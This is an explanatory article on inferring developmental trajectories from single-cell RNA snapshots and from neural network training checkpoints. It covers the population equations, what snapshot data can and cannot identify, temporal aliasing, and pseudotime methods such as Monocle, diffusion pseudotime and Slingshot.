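# Inferring developmental trajectories from single-cell snapshots and from neural network training checkpoints

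## What do a cell snapshot and a training checkpoint each record?

Trajectory inference reconstructs a process of change from records of separate moments. The term is most common in single-cell biology, where researchers want to know how a stem cell gives rise to neurons, blood or muscle, but the standard measurement kills each cell. Machine learning researchers have a similar problem. A neural network acquires its abilities over many thousands of small adjustments, and researchers usually have copies of it from only a few of those moments. The two fields already share some mathematics. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (Peyré, 2025) describes developing cells and the neurons of a network in training with the same family of equations. It is less clear how far researchers in the two fields make the same mistakes, which depends first on what each kind of record contains.

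### One cell, measured once

The cells of a body carry essentially the same DNA, but a neuron and a skin cell have different active genes. Cells copy their active genes into RNA, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts those copies in each cell.

Technicians first break a tissue apart into loose cells. *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common droplet method, in which a device then encloses each cell in a tiny droplet with a bead and chemicals that burst the cell. The bead carries short DNA strands that share a barcode identifying the cell, and each strand also has its own tag. The strands catch RNA by its poly(A) tail, a run of one repeated letter at the end of most messenger RNAs. An enzyme copies the caught RNA into DNA, and the laboratory pools the material from all the droplets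 and sequences it together. Software then sorts the molecules by barcode and uses the tags to avoid counting one molecule twice.

Each cell yields a list of about 20,000 counts, one per gene. *Towards a mathematical theory of trajectory inference* (Lavenant, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that a single study can now collect hundreds of thousands or millions of these lists. The counts are rough. Liu and colleagues point out that the method misses most RNA without a tail, two cells sometimes share a droplet, stray RNA contaminates the sample, and some cell types release their RNA more readily than others. *Studying stochastic systems biology of the cell with single-cell genomics data* (Gorin, Vastola and Pachter, 2023) stresses that most genes contribute few molecules or none. A zero may therefore mean that the gene was silent or that the method missed its RNA.

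Measuring a cell bursts it, so samples taken at different times contain different cells. Lavenant and colleagues therefore model the experiment with a separate population for each measurement time, stopped when that time is reached. A single sample can also contain cells at different stages of development. Gorin and colleagues treat a snapshot as an average over cells at different points of the same process. In a tissue that constantly renews itself, such as blood, one snapshot can include every stage from stem cell to mature cell.

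A few techniques avoid killing the cell. Chen, Guillaume-Gentil and colleagues (2022), in *Live-seq enables temporal transcriptomic recording of single cells*, drew about a picolitre of fluid from living cells with a microscopic probe. Between 85 and 89 percent of the cells survived, and the team profiled some of them twice, before and after a stimulus, but only 294 of the 641 samples were usable. Armbrust, Grosshauser and colleagues (2026), in *Non-destructive transcriptomics via vesicular export*, engineered living cells to release RNA in virus-like particles day after day, but the particles come from the culture as a whole. *A genetically encoded device for transcriptome storage in mammalian cells* (2026) describes protein shells that store a cell's earlier RNA inside the cell for more than seven days so that it can be read later. None of these techniques yet replaces the destructive method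 at the scale of a tissue atlas.

### Waddington's landscape and the population model

Most attempts to fill the gaps between snapshots begin from a picture by the biologist Conrad Hal Waddington. According to *A deterministic map of Waddington's epigenetic landscape for cell fate specification*, it first appeared in his book *An Introduction to Modern Genetics*. A ball representing the cell rolls down a surface cut by valleys. At each fork it enters one of the valleys, and each valley ends in a cell type. Ridges separate the fates, and steep valley walls return a disturbed cell to its course, a tendency Waddington called canalization. Lavenant and colleagues judge that essentially all trajectory inference methods rely on this picture, openly or tacitly. However, *Incorporating stochastic gene expression, signaling-mediated intercellular interactions, and regulated cell proliferation* (2025)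 argues that noise in gene regulation makes the landscape much less general than it looks. It argues instead for a "Waddington vector field", a map of arrows that need not all point down one hill.

Lavenant and colleagues put the picture into an equation. Let X be the state of a cell, a point in a space with one axis per gene. Over a short time dt the state changes by

dX = v(t, X) dt + σ dB.

The first term is the **drift**, where the vector v gives the average direction and speed of change for a cell in state X at time t. In Waddington's landscape v = −∇Ψ, where Ψ is the height of the surface, so drift points straight downhill. The second term is the **diffusion**, where dB is a random jolt with no preferred direction and σ sets its size. If the interval becomes a hundred times shorter, the drift shrinks a hundredfold but the typical jolt shrinks only tenfold, so over short intervals noise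 makes the direction of the drift hard to detect.

Cells also divide and die, which the equation for a single cell leaves out. The model gives each cell a random clock that rings at rate 1/τ. When the clock rings, the cell divides with probability p_b or dies with probability p_d. Net **growth** is then J = (p_b − p_d)/τ. If the clock rings once a day on average and three rings in four bring a division, J is 0.5 per day and the population grows by about 65 percent daily. For the density ρ of cells in each state, all this adds up to

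∂ρ/∂t = −div(ρv) + (σ²/2) Δρ + Jρ,

with one term each for drift, diffusion and growth. A snapshot reflects only their sum. If a cell type rises from a tenth of the tissue to a fifth, other cells may have turned into it, or its own members may have divided faster than the rest.

The model also assumes that a cell's next move depends only on its present state and the time. *Optimal transport analysis reveals trajectories in steady-state systems* (Zhang, Afanassiev and colleagues, 2021) makes this assumption to keep the mathematics tractable, while acknowledging that real cells may violate it. RNA counts leave out proteins and the packing of DNA, so two cells with identical counts can develop differently.

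### Marginal, coupling and law on paths

For example, a tissue might have only two cells, one in state A and one in state B on Monday. On Wednesday, a second tissue, prepared identically, might have one cell in state C and one in state D.

The **marginals** are the distributions of states at each time, here half A and half B on Monday, and half C and half D on Wednesday. Even perfect snapshots would supply only the marginals. A **coupling** specifies which earlier states lead to which later ones. A could become C and B become D, A could become D and B become C, or each cell could be equally likely to become C or D. All three couplings fit the marginals exactly. Cell division and death add more possibilities. If the cell in state A divided and the cell in state B died, both of Wednesday's cells descend from A.

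Now suppose that on Tuesday both cells are in the same state, M. The couplings between neighbouring days are now certain, because A and B both lead to M, and M leads to C or D equally often. But these couplings don't determine whether cells that began in A end in C. Only the **law on paths** does, because it assigns a probability to each whole route: A–M–C, A–M–D, B–M–C and B–M–D. If the process has no memory, each route has probability one quarter. If cells in M differ in some way that the RNA counts don't capture, A–M–C and B–M–D might each have probability one half and the other two routes zero.

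When a cell divides, its developmental path branches. Lavenant and colleagues follow a single line of descent by choosing one daughter at random at each division. They also prove that, when cells neither divide nor die, the distributions of cell states at each time can determine the probability distribution over paths, but only under strong assumptions about drift and noise.

### One network, saved many times

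A neural network turns an input into an output by way of its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them. Training starts from random weights and repeats one operation. The program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures its error with a loss function L, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇L(w_t).

Here, in the update rule for gradient descent, w stands for all the weights together, t counts steps, and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. The process looks much like Waddington's ball rolling downhill, but the likeness is only partial because each step uses a fresh batch of data, which slightly changes the surface.

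Engineers usually train large language models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each step using running estimates of the gradient's mean and mean square. These estimates are the core of the **optimizer state**. Two copies of a network with identical weights but different estimates will take different next steps. A checkpoint that holds only weights is enough to run the network, but continuing training exactly also requires the optimizer state and the position in the training data. So a checkpoint can leave out part of the training state, just as RNA counts leave out part of a cell's state, but an engineer can choose to include the rest in the checkpoint.

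Chance enters training through the **random seed**, the number that starts the program's random number generator. In the *PolyPythias* runs (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the seed determines the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Once the seed, data, code and settings are fixed, little chance remains apart from small rounding differences in parallel hardware. Diffusion, in the sense of the cell equation, therefore describes how runs with different seeds spread apart, not how a single run with a fixed seed behaves.

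The best-known public series of checkpoints is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). It covers 16 language models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, each trained for 143,000 steps with about 2.1 million tokens (word fragments) per step. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. The release also includes a tool that recovers the exact batch used at any step.

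Even in this series, neighbouring late checkpoints are 1,000 updates and about two billion tokens apart. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) studies the net displacement from one Pythia checkpoint to the next, so a weight that rises for 500 updates and falls back over the next 500 appears not to have moved. The closely spaced early checkpoints also stop too soon for some purposes. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that several known circuits, small working parts inside the network, form between steps 1,000 and 5,000, where the public series has five checkpoints, compared with eleven in the first 512 steps.

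Still, a checkpoint series follows one network, so nobody has to infer that the network at step 6,000 descends from the network at step 5,000, as they would with cells. A checkpoint also records every weight at the precision of the saved file, whereas a cell yields only a sparse sample of its RNA. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because a gene has a name and often a known function, and a single weight has neither. Researchers can also repeat a run with a change, but biologists cannot return a cell to an earlier day and alter what happens next. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7 percent and the last 21 percent of some runs on text altered so that most gendered pronouns were feminine, which lowered the models' scores on a targeted measure of gender bias.

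In the terms of the two-cell example, snapshots provide well-sampled marginals but no coupling between them. A checkpoint series provides a single draw from the distribution over paths, observed at 154 checkpoints, and almost no information about how much other draws would vary.

### Three populations in networks

The methods of cell biology analyze populations, so they apply to neural networks only where there is a population to study. There are three candidate populations, each missing something different.

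| | Cells in a tissue | Many runs | Many inputs | Many units or features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One cell | One training run | One test question | One neuron, or one feature |
| State | About 20,000 RNA counts | All the weights | The network's answer or activations | A neuron's own weights, or a feature's direction |
| Source of variation | Molecular noise, signals from other cells | Initial weights and batches | Differences between the questions | Different starting weights, different roles |
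| Growth | Division and death | None, unless researchers drop failed runs | None | None for neurons; features can appear, split or vanish |
| Same individual at two times? | Almost never | Yes | Yes | Neurons yes, within a run; features only by matching |
| Chief gap | The coupling | Enough runs to estimate the marginal | Inputs outside the test set | The coupling between features |

Van der Wal and colleagues built the first kind of population by adding nine seeds to each of five small Pythia sizes, for a total of 50 runs, ten per size. Each checkpoint can be traced to its run, so the coupling from checkpoint to checkpoint is known. But ten points in a space of up to 410 million dimensions can suggest a typical course while revealing little about the shape of the distribution. Two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in their loss and ended as outliers in accuracy. A researcher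 with only one of those two runs would have mistaken an unusual course for a typical one. Each new seed also changed both the initial weights and the batches, so a difference between two of these runs cannot be attributed to either cause.

Inputs can be treated as a population because a researcher can test every checkpoint on the same thousand questions without damaging the model. The coupling is therefore available, since each answer can be matched to the answer to the same question at the next checkpoint, but it is lost if only accuracy is recorded. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at one checkpoint and 60 at the next. The number it got right both times could be anything from 20 to 60. Accuracy is a marginal, so finding that number requires the individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers between seeds using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement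 that is 0 at chance level and 1 when all answers match. Accuracy was generally similar across seeds of the same model size, but agreement with the first seed peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled near 0.5, so runs with similar scores often gave different answers. Unlike cells, the questions do not develop on their own, because all the answers depend on one changing set of weights. A test set also does not directly measure how the model handles inputs it leaves out.

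Mathematically, the neurons within one network are the closest counterpart to cells. Peyré describes a network with a single hidden layer as a cloud of particles, one per neuron, where each particle's position is that neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Training moves the particles, and each one's movement depends on the positions of the others. This theory is well developed only for such shallow networks. Each neuron keeps its number throughout a run, so a researcher can track it from one checkpoint to the next. Comparing runs with different seeds requires matching neurons by similarity, because the numbering is arbitrary and shuffling the neurons leaves the network's output unchanged.

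Features are hard to match between checkpoints even within a single run. A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's activations that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as text in French, and it usually involves many neurons at once. A researcher who extracts features separately from two checkpoints gets two lists with no shared numbering. Some features may have split, merged or disappeared in between, as cells divide and die. The researcher knows all the weights at both steps but still lacks the coupling between the features.

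## What can snapshots determine, even with unlimited data?

Larger samples and more frequent sampling would remove some of the ambiguity in the two-cell example, but not all of it. A property of a process is **identifiable** from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it uniquely. *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots* (Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues, 2018) explains why the movements of developing cells are not identifiable from snapshots. Snapshots do not show cells entering or leaving the sampled population. The average movement through a state does not show how much individual cells differ. Cells can circulate among states without changing how many are in each, and features that RNA counts omit, such as the packing of DNA, can influence a cell's path for a long time. Later work has proved what becomes identifiable if researchers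 assume that some of these problems are absent.

### Flows that leave the density unchanged

Without growth, the population equation of the previous section is called the Fokker–Planck equation:

∂ρ/∂t = −div(ρv) + (σ²/2) Δρ.

Here ρv is the flow of cells that the drift produces, and its divergence, div(ρv), is the net rate at which this flow carries cells away from a point. Drift raises the density in a small region when it brings in more cells than it carries away, while noise spreads cells from crowded regions into emptier ones.

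Drift therefore changes the density only where arrivals and departures differ. Suppose a second field h satisfies div(ρh) = 0. Then h carries as many cells into each region as out of it, so the drifts v and v + h change the density in the same way at that moment.

For example, suppose the cells form a round Gaussian cloud in a plane and each circles the centre at rate ω, so that h = ω(−y, x). Each cell moves along a circle of constant density, so the cloud looks the same at every instant whether or not it rotates. The cell cycle is a real oscillation of a similar kind, and Weinreb and colleagues point out that no static snapshot could establish that it exists.

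In *Beyond Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Malysheva (2026) prove that a changing population need not reveal circulation. Under mild technical conditions, any smooth sequence of densities can be explained by a drift that is at each moment the slope of some landscape, with no circulation. A researcher who fits a separate drift at each time can therefore always match the data perfectly with zero circulation, whatever the cells did. When Nguyen and Malysheva added a rotation to simulated data, a method of this type matched the marginals to machine precision but recovered none of the rotation. They also prove that, for Gaussian marginals, even an infinite sample would not reduce the error.

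Average displacement doesn't help in choosing a coupling either, because it equals the later mean minus the earlier mean, and the marginals fix both. In the two-cell example, sending A to C and B to D gives the same average as sending A to D and B to C. For this reason, *Identifying the Predictable Drift of a Semimartingale from Marginal Laws* (2026) argues against comparing trajectory methods by their mean displacements.

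### Growth that looks like movement

Suppose the activity x of one gene follows a bell curve across the cells of a tissue, with mean m and variance s². In one tissue, no cell divides or dies and x rises in every cell at speed u, so the bell curve shifts right at speed u without changing shape.

In a second tissue no cell changes its state at all. Instead, cells above the mean divide more than they die, and cells below it die more than they divide, with net growth

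J = (u/s²)(x − m).

Gains and losses cancel, so the number of cells stays constant. The equation ∂ρ/∂t = Jρ then has the same solution as before, a bell curve of variance s² whose mean moves at speed u. If s is 1 and u is 0.5 per day, the growth rate required one unit above the mean is 0.5 per day, the same as in the earlier example of a dividing population. Direct measurements of division and death would separate the two cases, but more cells, more time points or an exact count of the whole tissue would not.

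Real data usually determine even less, because sequencing gives only the relative abundance of cell states, as Lavenant and colleagues note. They warn that a method that neglects growth will infer false movement to account for cells that appeared or vanished. *PACE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in experiments that reprogram mouse cells into stem cells. The new stem cells multiply quickly while supporting cells called stromal cells die, so matching the marginals can make it look as if the dying stromal cells became stem cells.

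Even a correct net growth rate does not determine the separate birth and death rates. In the branching model, J = 0.5 per day if a cell's clock rings once a day and the cell divides at 75 percent of rings and dies at the rest. J is also 0.5 per day if the clock rings five times a day and the cell divides at 55 percent of rings. The two populations grow equally fast on average, but a third of single-cell lineages eventually die out in the first and about 82 percent in the second. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Elysium*, stress that snapshots cannot reveal which combination of individual events took place. They also count more than births and deaths as events. A cell may "exit" by dying, maturing out of the sampled tissue or getting lost in the laboratory, and an apparent "entry" may only mean that the later experiment captured cells more efficiently.

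Modellers resolve this ambiguity by choosing what to penalise. *Simulation-free Unbalanced Dynamic Optimal Transport with General Growth Penalty* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard quadratic penalty treats division and death equally, which is a poor assumption for a tissue with much division and little death. Its method allows unequal penalties. Modellers have to choose them using biological knowledge, because the snapshots do not determine them.

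### Two processes with the same equilibrium

Circulation and growth are not the only sources of ambiguity. Guan, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Flow SDEs Have Unique Transient Population Dynamics*, give an example with one dimension, no rotation and no growth:

dX = −X dt + dW and dY = −10Y dt + √10 dW,

where dW is a random jolt like dB in the equation for a single cell. Both processes pull a cell back towards zero while noise pushes it away. For a process of the form dZ = −θZ dt + σ dW, the two effects balance when the variance is σ²/(2θ). That is 1/2 for X and 10/20 = 1/2 for Y. Once either population has settled, every snapshot is the same bell curve.

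But the cells behave very differently, because Y is X run at ten times the speed. The correlation between a cell's state now and its state a time t later is e^(−θt). After 0.1 time units it is about 0.90 for X and 0.37 for Y, which are also the expected positions of a cell that starts at 1. Guan and colleagues prove that multiplying the drift by any positive number α and the noise by √α leaves an equilibrium distribution unchanged. Snapshots of a population at equilibrium therefore can't determine how fast its cells move. Measuring the same cells twice would distinguish X from Y.

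### Two rotations with the same snapshots

The next ambiguity comes from the gaps between snapshots. Nguyen and Malysheva consider an elongated Gaussian cloud in a plane. Each cell drifts towards the centre at rate a while turning around it at rate ω, with equal noise in all directions. If Σ₀ is the cloud's initial covariance matrix, which records its width in each direction, and R is the rotation through angle ωt, then in the notation used here

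Σ_t = e^(−2at) R Σ₀ Rᵀ + (σ²/2a)(1 − e^(−2at)) I.

The first term is the original ellipse, turned and shrunk. The second is a round contribution from the noise, which rotation does not affect.

Snapshots taken at a regular interval D can't distinguish a cloud rotating at rate ω from one rotating at ω + π/D. The faster cloud turns exactly half a circle further in each interval, and an ellipse looks the same after half a turn. This is **temporal aliasing**, which also makes a wheel on film appear to turn slowly or backwards.

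Nguyen and Malysheva tested the case ω = 0.8 and D = 0.5, in which the slow cloud turns about 23 degrees between snapshots and the fast one about 203 degrees. The two clouds' covariances agreed to within 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at five sampled times, but halfway between two snapshots the clouds were at right angles to each other. A rate of ω − π/D, which turns the cloud 157 degrees in the opposite direction, fits the snapshots just as well, so they do not determine even the direction of rotation.

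A single snapshot at the halfway point would separate the two rates here, whereas no sampling schedule could have helped with the spinning round cloud. Measuring infinitely many cells at evenly spaced times would not help. Uneven spacing would, because if the ratio of two intervals is irrational, no wrong rate fits both.

### What assumptions make recoverable

Lavenant and colleagues exclude circulation by assuming that the drift is the downhill slope of a landscape, v = −∇Ψ, which may change over time. They also assume that the noise level σ is known, that no cell divides or dies, and that the space of cell states is finite in extent and has no edges. Under these assumptions, the marginals at every moment determine a unique law on paths. It is the law closest to pure random motion among all those with the same marginals.

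"Closest" refers to relative entropy, the average under one law of the logarithm of the ratio between the two laws' probabilities. For a process with drift v, the relative entropy to pure noise is

H = constant + (1/2σ²) E ∫ |v|² dt,

where the constant depends only on the starting distribution and E is an average over paths. H thus measures how much steering the cells need. If v is the sum of a slope g and an invisible circulation h, the average of |v|² is the average of |g|² plus the average of |h|², because the condition div(ρh) = 0 makes the cross term vanish. Circulation adds to the cost and contributes nothing to the marginals, so the minimum contains none.

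The theorem recovers the true dynamics because it assumes they have no circulation. If a tissue's dynamics do have circulation, the same minimisation still returns a single, wrong answer. Lavenant and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, in which the estimate converges to the true law as measurement times become denser, even with only a few cells per time. They do not establish how quickly it converges.

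The assumption of known noise is a problem because biologists rarely know how large the noise is. Guan and colleagues describe how earlier proofs, including one that Weinreb and colleagues popularised in biology, led almost everyone to fix the noise level σ in advance. They illustrate the resulting error with cells that move at random on a flat landscape. If σ is set too high, the cells spread less than they would with that much noise, so the fitted drift includes a false pull towards the middle, whereas setting σ too low produces a false push outwards. In Waddington's picture of development, a researcher could mistake the false pull for a valley, and therefore for a cell type.

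Their theorem removes the need to know σ. If the landscape does not change with time and the noise is constant, the marginals over a period determine both Ψ and σ if and only if the population is out of equilibrium. The proof is short. Suppose that two pairs, (Ψ₁, σ₁) and (Ψ₂, σ₂), give the same marginals, with σ₁ larger than σ₂. Subtracting one Fokker–Planck equation from the other leaves

0 = div(ρ∇(Ψ₁ − Ψ₂)) + ((σ₁² − σ₂²)/2) Δρ.

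This is the condition for ρ to be the equilibrium of a third process, with landscape Ψ₁ − Ψ₂ and noise variance σ₁² − σ₂². Such a process has at most one equilibrium. Since the density ρ must satisfy the condition at every moment, it cannot change over time. If the two noise levels are equal, the landscapes are equal by the earlier result.

A corollary shows that three snapshots can replace continuous observation. If the true process belongs to a countable list of candidates with smooth landscapes and the same starting distribution, three distinct marginals at randomly chosen times identify it with probability 1. All the models a computer can represent form such a list. But the result assumes exact marginals, so it doesn't indicate how many cells an experiment would need to tell two similar candidates apart.

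Lavenant and colleagues allow the landscape to change but must know the noise level, while Guan and colleagues can leave the noise unknown but need a fixed landscape. If the landscape can change and the noise is also unknown, snapshots don't determine the dynamics. For example, a cloud of cells centred on zero whose variance at time t equals t could come from cells moving at random with σ = 1 on a flat landscape, or from cells moving outwards without noise at velocity x/(2t). Nguyen and Malysheva's result about landscape explanations implies that this ambiguity is typical, because if the landscape can change freely, some landscape fits the same marginals at any assumed noise level.

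Nguyen and Malysheva instead allow circulation but require a single drift field, constant in time, to explain all the marginals, again with known noise. A circulation that leaves the density unchanged at one time may then change it at another. Write s₁ and s₂ for the gradients of log ρ at the two times. If a circulation h has no effect on the density at the first time, its effect at the second is proportional to h · (s₂ − s₁), which is zero only if h is perpendicular to the change in s. For example, s points at the centre of a round cloud, so a rotation about the centre is perpendicular to s everywhere and leaves the density unchanged. Once the cloud has become elongated, the same rotation turns it and so changes the density.

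The number of differently shaped marginals needed depends on m, the number of independent directions in which the cells' states vary. Each additional shape reveals one more direction of flow at each point. For Gaussian marginals with a common mean and generic shapes, Nguyen and Malysheva prove that K ≥ m times are necessary and sufficient to rule out every hidden circulation that a polynomial can describe. Simpler classes need fewer times, and two suffice if the drift is linear. But the theorem assumes that the researcher knows both the density and its instantaneous rate of change at each of the K times. Separate snapshots do not provide the rate of change, so they cannot rule out the aliased rotations, even though the drift of those rotations is linear and constant in time.

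Their simulations suggest that recovery is difficult even in favourable conditions. With motion in four dimensions, five snapshots and 40,000 samples per snapshot, the average error was about 75 percent of the planted circulation, compared with 100 percent for a guess of zero. In one trial with 200,000 samples per snapshot, the error was 28 percent. Taking snapshots closer together guards against aliasing, but it can make the error much larger. Compressing the five snapshots into about a seventh of the time raised the error from about 80 percent to more than 2,500 percent, because the cloud hardly changed shape between snapshots.

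### The assumptions in a living tissue

Cells have internal cycles, which a model whose drift follows a landscape leaves out. How much this matters in practice depends on whether a cycle is part of how a cell reaches its fate. Weinreb and colleagues tested their method, which assumes no oscillation, on both kinds of case. When they added a rotation to a simple simulated differentiation process, the predicted fates still correlated above 0.9 with the true ones. They then simulated a gene circuit that oscillates until it escapes into one of two stable states. The method identified the cells that had already committed, but it could not predict the fates of those still oscillating and underestimated how long they kept oscillating. A dividing blood precursor may resemble the first case, while a tissue whose cells' fates depend on the phase of an internal clock would resemble the second.

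Assuming constant, known noise means assuming that expression fluctuates by the same, measured amount in every gene and cell type. But genes switch on in bursts, some much more irregularly than others. Errors in the assumed values affect some conclusions more than others. In the simple differentiation simulation, Weinreb and colleagues supplied noise and growth values that were wrong by up to a factor of five. The predicted order of the cells still had a correlation above 0.93 with the truth, but for predicted fate the matching lower bound was 0.77.

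The assumption that cells neither divide nor die is false for an embryo, a tumour or bone marrow. Researchers can take growth rates from other experiments, as Weinreb and colleagues did for mouse blood, and later algorithms estimate them. The uniqueness theorems above do not cover tissues whose growth rates are unknown.

A drift field can stay constant while the tissue changes, but only if the recorded state contains everything that affects how a cell changes next. If a signal from neighbouring cells arrives on the third day and the data omit it, cells with identical RNA counts will change differently on the second day and the fourth. Measuring proteins, chromatin and signals as well would help restore the assumption of constant drift, but Nguyen and Malysheva point out that this also raises m and therefore the number of differently shaped snapshots required.

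Snapshots can sometimes reveal that a variable is missing. Nguyen and Malysheva took a rotating two-dimensional system and kept only one coordinate. No constant linear drift in that coordinate could fit the resulting changes in variance, so an analyst limited to such models would have noticed that something was missing. But when they started the full system at equilibrium, every snapshot fitted a model with no rotation, even though the system was circulating at a rate of 1.5.

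Being out of equilibrium is the easiest condition to check. Embryos and healing wounds meet it, but healthy adult blood, skin and gut do not, because their mix of cells stays roughly the same from month to month even though cells pass through continually. The theorem of Guan and colleagues therefore doesn't help with these tissues. Weinreb and colleagues could still order blood cells from one snapshot, but they had to supply estimates of where cells enter and leave and how noisy the cells are.

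### What carries over to training runs

The checkpoints of one training run are already linked, so the coupling problem does not arise. If the weights circled while the loss stayed flat, they would visibly change between checkpoints, unless the checkpoints fell at the same point of the cycle. Such circulation is a realistic possibility, as Nguyen and Malysheva include stochastic optimisation, the family of methods used to train networks, among their examples of systems with circulating dynamics.

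In one of their experiments, they simulated particles with a built-in nonlinear circulation and first followed the same particles through all five measurement times. Their better estimator recovered the circulation with an error of 21 percent. When they instead sampled different particles at each time, as sequencing samples different cells, its error rose to 101 percent, no better than assuming no circulation. The particles obeyed the same equation in both cases, so the recovery depended on tracking individual particles over time.

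Tracking individuals over time does not make every quantity easy to estimate. *When do trajectories matter?* (2026) compares counts of individuals with tracked paths in models of random walks. Counts alone could leave the parameters of motion structurally non-identifiable when walkers had no preferred direction, meaning that no amount of count data would determine them. For walkers with a preferred direction, tracked paths could leave the parameters practically non-identifiable, meaning that the available data constrained them too loosely to be useful. Combining the two kinds of data reduced both problems. A single neural network training run likewise provides only one tracked path.

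Aliasing does carry over to checkpoints, in a slightly weaker form. An ellipse looks the same after half a turn, but a list of weights does not, so two rotation rates must differ by a whole turn per interval, 2π/D, to give identical checkpoints. Suppose that some weights complete a cycle every 990 steps and the program saves every 1,000. At each save, the cycle is one ninety-ninth of a turn further on, so the saved series shows a smooth oscillation with a period of 99,000 steps. A cycle of exactly 1,000 steps would be invisible. Regular spacing, the usual choice for the later part of a run, is the worst for avoiding aliasing. The remedy is to restart from a checkpoint and save more often. How much happens between real checkpoints has to be measured, as discussed later.

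Missing variables are also a problem when a checkpoint lacks its optimizer state. The learning rate usually changes on a schedule, so the drift varies over time, but the engineer wrote the schedule and can include it in the model.

An ensemble of training runs is as ambiguous as a tissue if researchers keep only its marginals, meaning the distribution of scores at each checkpoint. Suppose a study trains 100 networks and publishes a histogram of their accuracy at each checkpoint, and every histogram has half the runs near 40 percent and half near 80 percent. Each run may have stayed at its own level, or all of them may have switched levels at every checkpoint. The histograms fit both cases equally well, just as the settled bell curve fit both X and Y. Publishing each run's scores under its own label would show which case occurred and takes almost no extra work.

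Discarding failed training runs changes the distribution of an ensemble much as growth changes that of a cell population. If eight runs score 60 percent and two score 30 percent, the mean is 54 percent. Dropping the two low-scoring runs raises the mean to 60 percent although no network has improved, just as the bell curve moved to the right without any cell changing its state.

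## How are cells put in developmental order, and what clock should order checkpoints?

Cells collected at the same moment are often at different stages of the same process, so biologists can try to put them in order. **Pseudotime** is a cell's position in this order, a number computed from how similar the cells' RNA counts are. In *Concepts and limitations for learning developmental trajectories from single cell genomics*, Tritschler, Büttner and colleagues (2019) write that all the methods assume that cells with similar counts are at similar stages and that the sample includes every transition in the process. They stress that the order contains no information about elapsed time or how fast a cell progresses.

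Unlike cells, checkpoints are already in order, because each one has a step number. But step 5,000 of one run may be at the same stage as step 2,000 of another, so researchers who compare runs still have to choose a clock.

### A tree through the cells

Identical cells can yield different numbers of molecules, so analysts first rescale each cell's counts to make cells comparable. Luecken and Theis (2019) call this step normalization in *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis*. Analysts then usually select informative genes and compress their counts into a few dimensions, because distances between points can be unreliable in a space with thousands of dimensions.

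*The dynamics and regulators of cell fate decisions* (2014) introduced Monocle, which adapted an earlier method for ordering tissue samples. In the software's manual, *Monocle*, Trapnell and Cacchiarelli (2014) order human myoblasts, the precursors of muscle cells, which begin to mature when switched to a new culture medium. The user first picks the genes that define progress, for example those whose activity differs between the two media. Monocle reduces the activity of these genes to two dimensions and links the cells by a **minimum spanning tree**, the set of links that connects all the cells with the least total length. It takes the longest path through the tree as the main line of development and places the remaining cells around it.

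Suppose four cells lie along a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7. The tree joins neighbours with links of length 1, 2 and 4. The pseudotimes measured along the tree from the first cell are 0, 1, 3 and 7. Those measured from the last cell are 7, 6, 4 and 0, which reverses the order. If the user wrongly starts from the third cell, the pseudotimes are 3, 2, 0 and 4, which puts the cells in the order third, second, first, fourth.

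The tree doesn't show which end comes first, so Monocle has a setting that reverses the direction. The user also sets the number of branches. Trapnell and Cacchiarelli chose two branches because they knew that fibroblasts, a different cell type, had contaminated the culture, and a single path would have mixed them with the muscle cells.

A tree that links individual cells is fragile, because one stray cell between two groups can change the main path. *Slingshot* (Street, Risso and colleagues, 2018) reordered 212 of the muscle cells using 50 random subsamples, each with about 63 percent of the cells. The order from Monocle, which builds this kind of tree, varied more than that of any other method tested. Monocle 2 fits a smoother tree and finds branches automatically, but it often finds too many.

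### Random walks between similar cells

Diffusion pseudotime avoids relying on any single path. Haghverdi, Büttner and colleagues (2016), in *Diffusion pseudotime robustly reconstructs lineage branching*, imagine a walker who steps at random from cell to cell and prefers similar cells. A matrix T holds the probability of each step. Two cells count as close if walks that start from them tend to visit the same cells:

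dpt(x, y) = ‖M(x, ·) − M(y, ·)‖, where M = T̃ + T̃² + T̃³ + …

The term T̃ᵗ describes walks of t steps, so M adds up walks of every length. After many steps, a walk visits each cell at a fixed rate, wherever it started. T̃ is T with this common long-run part removed, because otherwise the sum would grow without limit. The norm ‖·‖ gives more weight to differences at rarely visited cells. The user chooses a root cell r, and the pseudotime of cell x is dpt(x, r).

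For example, take three cells A, B and C in a row. A walker at B steps to A or C with equal probability, and a walker at either end stays put or steps to B with equal probability. The formula puts C about 1.73 times as far from A as B is, although C is two steps away and B is one. It orders the cells correctly, but the spacing between them depends partly on the choice of formula.

To find a branch, the method measures pseudotime twice, once from the root and once from the cell farthest from the root. Along the path between these two cells, one pseudotime rises as the other falls, while along a side branch both rise together. The branch point is where this relationship changes. Cells near it can be hard to assign. In Street and colleagues' two-lineage simulations, the first split left an average of 44 percent of cells without a branch.

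### Smooth curves through clusters

Slingshot, the method of Street and colleagues, starts from groups of similar cells, because the average of a group is less noisy than any one cell. It builds the minimum spanning tree between clusters, with the distance

d² = (x̄₁ − x̄₂)ᵀ (S₁ + S₂)⁻¹ (x̄₁ − x̄₂),

where x̄ is a cluster's centre and S its covariance matrix. Two centres four units apart are at distance 2.8 if each cluster has variance 1 along the line between them, but only 1.4 if each has variance 4. Clusters that stretch towards each other therefore count as closer. This mattered for 616 cells from the smelling tissue of adult mice, where ordinary distance produced a false branch early in development.

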